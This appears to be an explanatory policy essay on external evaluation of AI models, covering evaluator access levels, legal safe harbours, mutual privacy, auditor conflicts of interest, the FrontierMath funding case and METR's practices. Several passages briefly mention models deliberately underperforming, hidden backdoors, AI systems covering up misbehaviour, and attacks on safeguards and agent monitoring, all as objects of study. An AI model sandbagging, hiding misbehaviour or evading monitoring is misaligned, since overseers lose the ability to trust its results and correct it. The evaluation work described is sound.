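Pooling the money and assigning the evaluators would together address more of these problems than any single remedy. The cost is probably bearable for a handful of frontier developers, but the arrangement would be excessive for every shop chatbot. The hardware chain could get some of the benefit by choosing the auditor itself and having the software company pay. The auditor would then depend on the chain for future work, and the chain has every reason to want to know about the bleach.

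## Access to models and legal protection for evaluators

Even an auditor under no pressure from the developer may have too little access to a model to reach a sound finding. Suppose three evaluators give a model the same 200 questions about making dangerous substances and use the same scoring rule. The first tests the public product, which refuses most of the questions, and counts 20 correct answers (10%). The second tests a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse, and counts 120 (60%). The third can also fine-tune the model, by training it further on chosen examples, and counts 150 (75%).

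All three have followed the standard. The 10% figure measures what a member of the public gets by asking plainly, while the higher figures are better estimates of what the model can do.

### Model, information and time

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time.

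Model access can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the replies, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Black-box access can also include a helpful-only version of the model and a way to switch off the filters. Grey-box access adds limited access to the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, or the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access gives access to everything in the model, including activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it runs.

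Developers can give evaluators varying amounts of information about the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, their own test results, and their safety measures. For example, OpenAI once told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Full disclosure would have meant sharing the complete reports and transcripts.

In 2025, evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with each model. With three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed.

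More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, an evaluator who can read the model's probabilities needs only one pass through the questions to get the precision of unlimited trials, because the probabilities show the chance of a correct answer directly. This works for short answers, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test, but not for a model that reasons at length first. Other gaps in access are harder to fill. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find through prompts alone, even for someone who has the whole training set.

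### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) tells developers to give external evaluators "adequate access" to a model, including its internals "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. A developer and an evaluator could easily disagree about what that means for a particular model. The Code is more specific about time, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate for most risks and methods.

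Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each of the three standards in the glossary.

| Level | Access | A question it can answer | A question it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Prompts, helpful-only version, filters on or off, basic information | Does the model give dangerous help on request without its safeguards? | Does it have a backdoor that none of the prompts triggered? |
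| AL2, "the state of the art" | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities, filter responses and details of internal tests | Could someone bring out a dangerous ability with extra training? | Do its activations suggest that it is deliberately underperforming? |
| AL3, "more innovative" | Also full internals, full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data | Do its activations suggest that it is deliberately underperforming? | How will people use it after release? |

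They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results. They think developers could offer AL2 now. When they wrote, no external evaluators had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model, so the evidence for AL3 comes from models whose weights anyone can download.

The match with the Code is their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may read it differently. AL1 also includes the 20 business days, so an evaluator given one week had less than the proposed minimum. A higher level isn't better for every claim. For example, the shops' auditor could learn nothing about the assistant's filter from the rented model's activations. These levels describe what an evaluator can see, unlike the AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit gives.

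### Missed dangers and false alarms

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 of a certain kind gets past a model's safeguards. An evaluator whose account allows 200 such prompts has about an 18% chance of finding one that works. With 1,000 prompts the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 success is almost certain. An evaluator with white-box access may not need to search at random, because they can use the model's internals to find which changes bring a prompt closer to succeeding. A report of "no successful attacks" therefore means little unless it gives the number of attempts and the level of access.

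Limited access can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 hacking tasks once each, and the model has a 5% chance of succeeding at each one by luck. The model will succeed at least once about 64% of the time. With another week, the evaluator could repeat the successful task and find out whether the result was a fluke.

Missing information can have the same effect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams. The drawing looked like evidence of general reasoning, but people had already posted many TikZ animals online, and the model may have trained on them. Only someone able to search the training data could tell whether it had. An evaluator could similarly mistake a memorised recipe for the ability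 to design a new poison.

In the opening example, someone who had tested just the helpful-only version might warn that the public product answers 60% of dangerous questions, when it actually answers 10% of those asked plainly.

### The auditor's contract and the academic's account

An auditor can negotiate a contract that provides access to a named version of the model, its logs and a member of staff to answer questions, in return for confidentiality. An academic usually opens an ordinary account under the standard terms of service. Those terms may forbid attempts to get round safeguards, which a test of safeguards requires, and the developer can close the account halfway through a study. But the academic has signed no confidentiality agreement and can publish everything, while the auditor often has better evidence and less freedom to share it.

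American law protects some testers better than others. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports a warning by Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council that existing protections don't clearly cover tests for bias, toxicity or other harmful output. A researcher who tricks a chatbot into revealing passwords may be safer than one who tricks it into giving racist advice. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for this kind of AI research, partly because it thought the main obstacles were companies' terms of service and account bans.

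It is hard to know how much research these risks have prevented, since abandoned studies leave few traces. Geiger said that real examples would help campaigners make their case.

### Safe harbours

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks AI companies to commit to both a legal and a technical safe harbour. The first would protect good-faith, public-interest research from liability if the researchers follow established practice for disclosing vulnerabilities. The second would protect their accounts from termination. Researchers need both, because a company that promises not to sue can still end a project by closing an account. The most important condition is that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves.

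The EU Code now contains similar terms. Developers that sign it agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow the developer's disclosure procedure and don't deliberately cause disruption, misuse private data, endanger the public or make threats. The developer can delay publication by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases.

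This is stronger than a company's own policy, but the developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the access is for research on systemic risks. It probably wouldn't protect a student who tests household advice with an ordinary account.

Developers offer outsiders several other ways to evaluate their models. At the workshop Stanford HAI described, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad listed a network of paid testers, assessments by specialists and funding for independent research. Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Government institutes have had much deeper access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safeguards, along with design details and known weaknesses. METR also now has a team embedded at Anthropic. Few university groups get comparable access.

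A safe harbour also needs to specify whom a researcher should tell about a flaw. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, pointed out at the workshop that a flaw in a rented model affects every company that builds on it. Someone who tricks the hardware shops' assistant might have to warn the software company, the model's developer and other businesses that use the same model, and any of them might object to publication.

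### Access by right: the Digital Services Act

Companies can withdraw voluntary access. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle the next year. The EU's Digital Services Act instead gives researchers a legal route to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

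A researcher applies to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the outcome, discloses the funding, can keep the data secure and will publish the results free of charge. The research must help people understand or reduce systemic risks in the EU. The data and the period of access must be necessary for the research and proportionate to its purpose. The company has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. Any such request must propose an alternative, and the regulator makes the decision.

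Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a chatbot tells people to mix dangerous cleaning products. The researcher needs a sample of relevant questions and answers, but not users' names or their other conversations. A request for every conversation in Europe would be disproportionate. The same tests of necessity and proportionality would justify access to a model's activations for a study of deliberate underperformance, but not for the study of cleaning products.

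The Act has begun to apply to AI directly. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which makes its search function subject to the Act's audit and data-access duties (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

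The Act may give researchers only limited access to a model, though. It doesn't define "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms interpret the word narrowly, as ready-made sets of anonymous, aggregated numbers. On that reading, a researcher could get statistics about ChatGPT's searches but not a version of ChatGPT without safeguards. Enforcement is also slow. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over researchers' access. *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (Executive Digest, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave it another six months. The procedure is a good template for AI mainly because someone other than the company decides on access.

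### Protecting the model and the test

Evaluators have secrets too. Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with two pairs of sets. The developer has information it wants to keep private (P_M) and needs other information from the evaluator (R_M). The evaluator likewise has private information (P_E) and needs information from the developer (R_E). They have a mutual privacy problem when both of these overlaps contain something:

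P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An auditor may need to know how a filter works, but the developer wants to hide those details from attackers. The developer may also want to watch the auditor's prompts to check that they stay within the agreed limits, but this would reveal the hidden test to the developer.

Most outside evaluators send their questions through the developer's servers, as MLCommons sometimes does, so the questions could end up in training data. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private set. Some companies promise certain customers not to retain their data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify that the promise was kept.

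| Method | What it protects | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | The developer's secrets | A breach may be hard to prove |
| Promise not to store or train on prompts | The test | The evaluator can't check it |
| Controlled interface, or work on the developer's premises | The model's weights | The developer can see the test |
| Zero-knowledge proof, which proves a result without revealing the model | The model | Existing designs let the developer see the audit |
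| Secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip | Both | A trial ran only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture |
| Trusted intermediary that runs the test | Both | Both sides have to trust it and give up some control |

NIST's blind tests use the last of these methods, with a government agency as the intermediary. The EU Code relies on developers' promises. In evaluations before release, developers may not store or analyse evaluators' prompts and the model's replies without permission. After release, they may analyse the results to manage systemic risk, but may not train on them without permission. Until evaluators can check such promises, the cautious course is to treat any question sent through a developer's servers as used, and to keep some questions unsent for the next model.

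Evaluators can also be too secretive about their methods. After an early evaluation by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer could provide most of that help by sharing more about the model. Evaluators might then spend time rediscovering what the company already knew, but they would keep their independence.

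### Developers' objections

Developers' security concerns have some basis. Researchers have used a model's word probabilities to work out details of its architecture. A leaked list of weaknesses in a filter would help attackers, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry ideas from one to another.

Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can let evaluators use many grey-box and white-box tools through a controlled interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers. Accounts can expire automatically, record every action and show each person only what the work requires. Banks and drug makers already admit inspectors under similar rules. This answer is convincing for word probabilities and supervised fine-tuning, but less so for full white-box access, because some of the privacy tools are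 still too slow or awkward for large models.

Two industry submissions in the German parliament's lobby register raised other objections. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* opposed a demand for "non-restrictive" access in a draft of the EU Code and argued that bug bounties and disclosure programmes should get more credit. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* argued that external assessment should be optional because there are few qualified assessors and the science is at an early stage.

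Bug bounties are useful but can't replace an evaluation. They reward people for finding a flaw, not for measuring how often it occurs, and a lack of reports may only mean that nobody looked hard. The shortage of assessors is a better argument, and the final Code allows for it. A developer that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator may go ahead, but must treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it judges the risk.

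### When a company refuses access

A standard for audits should apply that principle more widely. Before testing starts, the auditor should list the access that each claim requires and explain why, which also stops the auditor from demanding more than the work needs. If the company refuses some of that access, the report should record what the auditor asked for, what the company provided, why it refused the rest, and which claims the auditor could not assess. The finding for those claims should be "insufficient evidence". The Carnegie Mellon framework already has a grade for inadequate access, and financial auditors who can't get enough evidence have to qualify their opinion or decline to give one.

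Suppose the shops' auditor asks for the filter settings in all 40 shops and the software company supplies them for 31, all showing the filter switched on. The auditor can report that the filter was on in 31 shops and that the evidence is insufficient for the other nine. The contract requires the filter to run in every shop, so the company has not met the criterion and shouldn't get a certificate. Otherwise it could gain by withholding records.

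Readers also need to see these findings. Under the Code, developers must report to the EU's AI Office what access they gave external evaluators, but they can leave this out of the public summary. A standard could require the summary to include it.

Academics need a different rule, since companies can't give deep access to everyone who asks and may have good reasons to refuse an applicant. A researcher can still state in the paper what they requested and how the company responded, and limit the conclusions to the version they tested. If the company refused without giving a reason, the researcher should report that too.

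## Keeping commercial audits and research independent of each other

Suppose the shops' auditor and a university group both get the access they asked for, test the assistant and conclude that it is safe. If they used the same 650 prompts and scoring rule, a mistake in the prompts or the rule would have misled both. The shops therefore need someone who will look for such mistakes and has no reason to keep quiet about them.

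### Four jobs that can conflict

A shared method creates four jobs: writing the method, validating it by checking that it measures what it is supposed to, applying it for paying clients, and deciding who may work as an auditor.

A firm that both applies and validates a method has a conflict of interest when it finds a fault. The shops' assistant passed with 17 unsafe answers out of 650, below the limit of 23. Suppose the auditor's staff later notice that the scoring rule doesn't count an answer as unsafe when it leaves out a necessary warning. Rescoring raises the total to 25, so the assistant fails. If the firm used the same rule for 30 other clients, publishing the fault could mean withdrawing findings that those clients paid for. A university researcher who found the same fault would have no client findings to withdraw.

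| Jobs in one organisation | Conflict |
|---|---|
| Writing and validating | It would have to announce that its own work is faulty |
| Writing and applying | It can leave out whatever it is bad at testing, or require tools that only it sells |
| Writing and deciding who may audit | It can reject auditors who prefer a better method |
| Validating and applying | A fault it finds may undo findings its clients paid for |
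| Validating and deciding who may audit | A fault it finds casts doubt on the auditors it approved |
| Applying and deciding who may audit | It can keep out competitors and overlook its own mistakes |

The last combination is probably the worst, because it leaves nobody to discipline a bad auditor. Writing standards and applying them is the hardest combination to avoid, since people who run tests know most about what goes wrong with them. Staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which evaluate AI or could start to, helped write Brundage and colleagues' proposals for frontier auditing. Excluding them would have made the proposals worse, but other people should check whether the methods work.

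In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed a division of roles for independent verification organisations (IVOs). Lawmakers would decide whether products like the shops' assistant need an independent check. A standards body would write the requirements, research institutions would test the methods, and an IVO would evaluate the assistant. A separate oversight body would decide which IVOs are competent and recheck some of their finished work, chosen partly at random and partly in response to complaints, but would never evaluate products itself. If the software company disputed a finding, a different IVO would re-examine it. The finding would count only as evidence, and regulators, insurers and buyers would decide what to do about it.

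They also distinguish an evaluator's skill from the validity of the method, as forensic science does. Forensic laboratories take proficiency tests, which show whether their staff apply a method correctly. An auditor could pass such tests by correctly applying a bad scoring rule. Forensic science therefore uses separate "scientific foundation reviews" to examine whether there is good evidence for the method itself.

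Many of the bodies in this plan don't exist yet. The plan also lets a standards body act as a validator, so it could check its own work. In the United States, one government agency, NIST, could end up with all four jobs. It writes the AI 800-2 guidance and runs blind tests of companies' models, and Kalkar and colleagues name it as a possible validator. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have NIST's AI centre, CAISI, license most IVOs. NIST doesn't depend on clients' fees, so its conflict of interest would be milder than a private firm's. But it would still be embarrassing for NIST to announce that a method it had written, and that its licensed auditors had used for two years, didn't work.

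### How much a second opinion adds

Suppose an auditor and a researcher each pass unsafe systems 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will pass the same unsafe system 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10), so a pass from both would be strong evidence that a system is safe.

Now suppose they use the same flawed test, and the flaw accounts for 8 of the 10 percentage points. For example, the prompts may always name the chemicals, which real shoppers often don't. Let s be the chance that the flaw misleads both testers (8%), and q the chance that either makes a separate mistake when it doesn't:

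chance that one tester is wrong = s + (1 − s) × q = 10%

chance that both are wrong = s + (1 − s) × q²

The first equation gives a q of about 2.2%. Putting that into the second gives an 8.04% chance that both testers wrongly pass an unsafe system, about eight times the chance if their errors were independent. Even if ten more laboratories repeated the test, all the testers would still wrongly pass an unsafe system at least 8% of the time.

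Suppose a buyer is choosing in a market where 20% of the assistants are unsafe and safe ones always pass.

| Tests passed | Unsafe systems that pass | Chance that a system that passed is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| One standard test | 10% | 2.4% |
| Two tests with independent errors | 1% | 0.2% |
| Two tests with the shared flaw | 8% | 2.0% |
| The standard test and a cruder, unrelated one | 3% | 0.7% |

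The cruder test in the last row passes 30% of unsafe systems, three times as many as the standard test. It still catches many more of the unsafe systems missed by the first standard test than a second run of that test would, because it makes different mistakes. By the same arithmetic, an unrelated test would catch more than a second run even if it missed three-quarters of unsafe systems. A crude test that also failed many safe systems would be less useful, though, because people would soon learn to ignore it.

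Some researchers therefore need to depart from the standard. They could collect questions from real shoppers, use human graders instead of AI ones, or trace injuries and complaints back to what the assistant told people. It would help if they also ran the standard test on the same version of the product. Then, if the assistant passes one test and fails the other, they can rule out a change in the product and investigate the difference between the methods.

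Developing new tests needs its own funding, because a client who wants a certificate won't pay for an unrecognised test. Kalkar and colleagues' proposed fund for IVOs would set aside grants for new methods and keep decisions about those grants separate from decisions about who may audit. A protected reserve would pay for replications, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto.

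Two tests rarely have completely unrelated errors. The people who design them may have trained together and worry about the same dangers, so even teams using different software can overlook the same harm. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology that evaluators and AI companies' staff could form an ideological "monoculture".

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Because its value depended on secrecy, Epoch AI told the mathematicians who wrote the problems not to email the problems or use online editing tools, and had them sign confidentiality agreements. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of the mathematicians believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

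On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, far more than earlier models. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support. A few weeks later, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many contributors hadn't known about the funding, and reported second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers.

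Epoch AI confirmed most of this in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has all the problems and solutions except for a held-back set of 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI didn't mention who owned the problems or could see them.

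Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised in a reply to the LessWrong post. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming the funder, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI later stated that the agreement allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. It had told only some of them, so OpenAI's secrecy clause explains only part of the failure.

Besiroglu also reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Several readers wanted it in writing, but a contributor asked how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept to it. Another reader pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by scoring dozens of experimental models on the problems and continuing to develop the ones that do best. Other companies couldn't do that, because Epoch AI may not share the problems without OpenAI's written permission.

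Nothing in these accounts shows that OpenAI cheated. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the 25% score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had finished the held-back set. Besiroglu had described that set as one OpenAI hadn't seen. Under the terms Epoch AI later published, OpenAI receives the 50 problems but not their solutions, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

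The held-back set is also small, with only 50 problems. If a model solves about 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, and is equally good at the other 50, its two scores could easily differ by up to 13 points by chance. Comparing the two scores could reveal that a model had memorised most of the answers, but probably not that it had gained 5 or 10 points from OpenAI's access.

Epoch AI remains free to test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results. But OpenAI decides who else may see the problems, which makes it hard for outside researchers to validate the benchmark. A company shouldn't have that power over a test of its own models. Epoch AI has promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists paid work, including model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic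 in 2024.

### METR's research and its company assessments

METR does three of the four jobs. It writes evaluation methods, such as its estimates of the length of tasks AI agents can complete, studies the methods' faults, and uses them to assess companies' models. In autumn 2026 METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, a general paper on how AI systems could cover up misbehaviour, and the results of three weeks spent attacking OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. METR doesn't do the fourth job, deciding who may audit, and it has tried to discourage people from calling it an auditor. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR hadn't meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

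METR has strict rules on money. It is funded mainly by donations, which it can't accept from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it has little need for fees. It still relies on the companies for free access to their models.

Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance, generally charges the market rate for evaluations. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the result, as well as any other grants or investments from companies Apollo evaluates. Without the second rule, a company could pay a fixed fee and later reward a favorable report with a research grant. Apollo also bars staff from working on evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

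METR separates confidential work from its other work. According to *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026), only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and everyone else knows it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Each evaluation has its own private copy of the analysis code. METR shares its methods and tasks more widely among its staff, and eventually publishes much of that work. Staff may not use private information when they comment on a company, and should avoid sweeping statements, such as claims that no company is close to a certain ability. As a result, a METR researcher who knows from private information that a public claim is wrong may be unable to correct it.

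METR's rules on staff have attracted more criticism. Bak-Coleman's main complaint in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) is that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, requires evaluators to state only whether staff work for the company at the time of the evaluation. One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and METR could still truthfully answer "no". METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in its disclosures, but readers can't tell how much to discount a report because of a possible job offer. Taking that person off the project would have avoided the problem. Bak-Coleman also found that a former OpenAI employee had worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist didn't mention it. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about interests from the previous four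 years.

METR is unusually open about how its relationships affect what it publishes. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. But they could redact private information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have left the project without the public finding out, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

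METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the project's design and some of its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. An assessor can reasonably leave out weak claims, but comparing companies is one of researchers' main aims, and METR avoided it even though nobody was paying for the report.

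### What audits and research can share

Auditors and researchers can share code freely if it contains no confidential material. METR's arrangement, with public tools and a private copy for each evaluation, is a good model. If the shops' auditor improves the software that runs the prompts, researchers should get the improvement too.

Corrections should also be public, and all auditors should receive them at the same time. Otherwise one firm could use the better scoring rule to win clients while its competitors kept issuing bad findings. Somebody also has to decide what to do about old findings. In the earlier example, the correction raised the assistant's count of unsafe answers from 17 to 25, so the auditor should tell the shops, even if the certificate is valid for several more months. A correction that changed 17 to 18 would need only a note.

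Auditors see products in actual use, so audits can give researchers information that is otherwise hard to get. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs' results to reach standards bodies and validators as anonymous summaries of the tools used and recurring failures. An auditor might report, for example, that 9 of 40 shopping assistants misunderstood brand names. Anonymous summaries work well with 40 clients, but with four frontier developers, a detailed description of a failure may identify the company even without its name. The auditor may then have to wait to report the failure until the company gives permission or fixes it. METR's risk report used findings from its earlier work inside Anthropic, including some it had not discussed before.

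Trade secrets, shoppers' conversations and details of unfixed weaknesses should stay with the audit team. An auditor who learns how one client's filter works shouldn't use that knowledge in a paper or in advice to a competitor. Hidden test questions should also stay confidential while they are in use, though a few researchers could check them under a confidentiality agreement like the one suggested for AILuminate's graders. The auditor can release the questions once it has replaced them.

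Neither side should control the other's conclusions. An audit client shouldn't be able to stop a researcher from publishing a fault in the method because the fault affects the client's certificate. A researcher who wrote the test shouldn't be able to make an auditor change a finding, although the auditor should listen if the researcher says the audit firm has misused the test.

### If there are too few experts

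The most practical objection is that the field has too few people to fill four separate jobs. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, makes the related point that METR has to compete with the leading AI companies for talent.

Experts can move between the four jobs as long as they withdraw from cases where they have a conflict. Suppose there are 40 qualified experts, and 30% of them have a conflict over any given company. If they were divided evenly and permanently among the jobs, each job would have 10 experts, about 7 of them without a conflict. If they could move between jobs and had to withdraw only over conflicts, about 28 would be available for each case. Someone could audit the shops' assistant in spring and study how well AI graders work in autumn, but they shouldn't validate the scoring rule behind their own finding.

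This works less well for the largest developers. If 80% of the experts had worked for a company, owned its shares or hoped to join it, only 8 of the 40 would be left. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations with too little expertise form consortia. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing, in either direction, though these would have to be short at first.

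Experts with a conflict of interest can still contribute. Bak-Coleman describes a rule from two American heart associations, under which panel members with ties to the maker of a competing product may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. AI evaluators could do the same. For example, a former OpenAI engineer could explain to an audit team how the company's logs work, then leave the finding to colleagues who have never worked there. The report would state the engineer's connection to the company.
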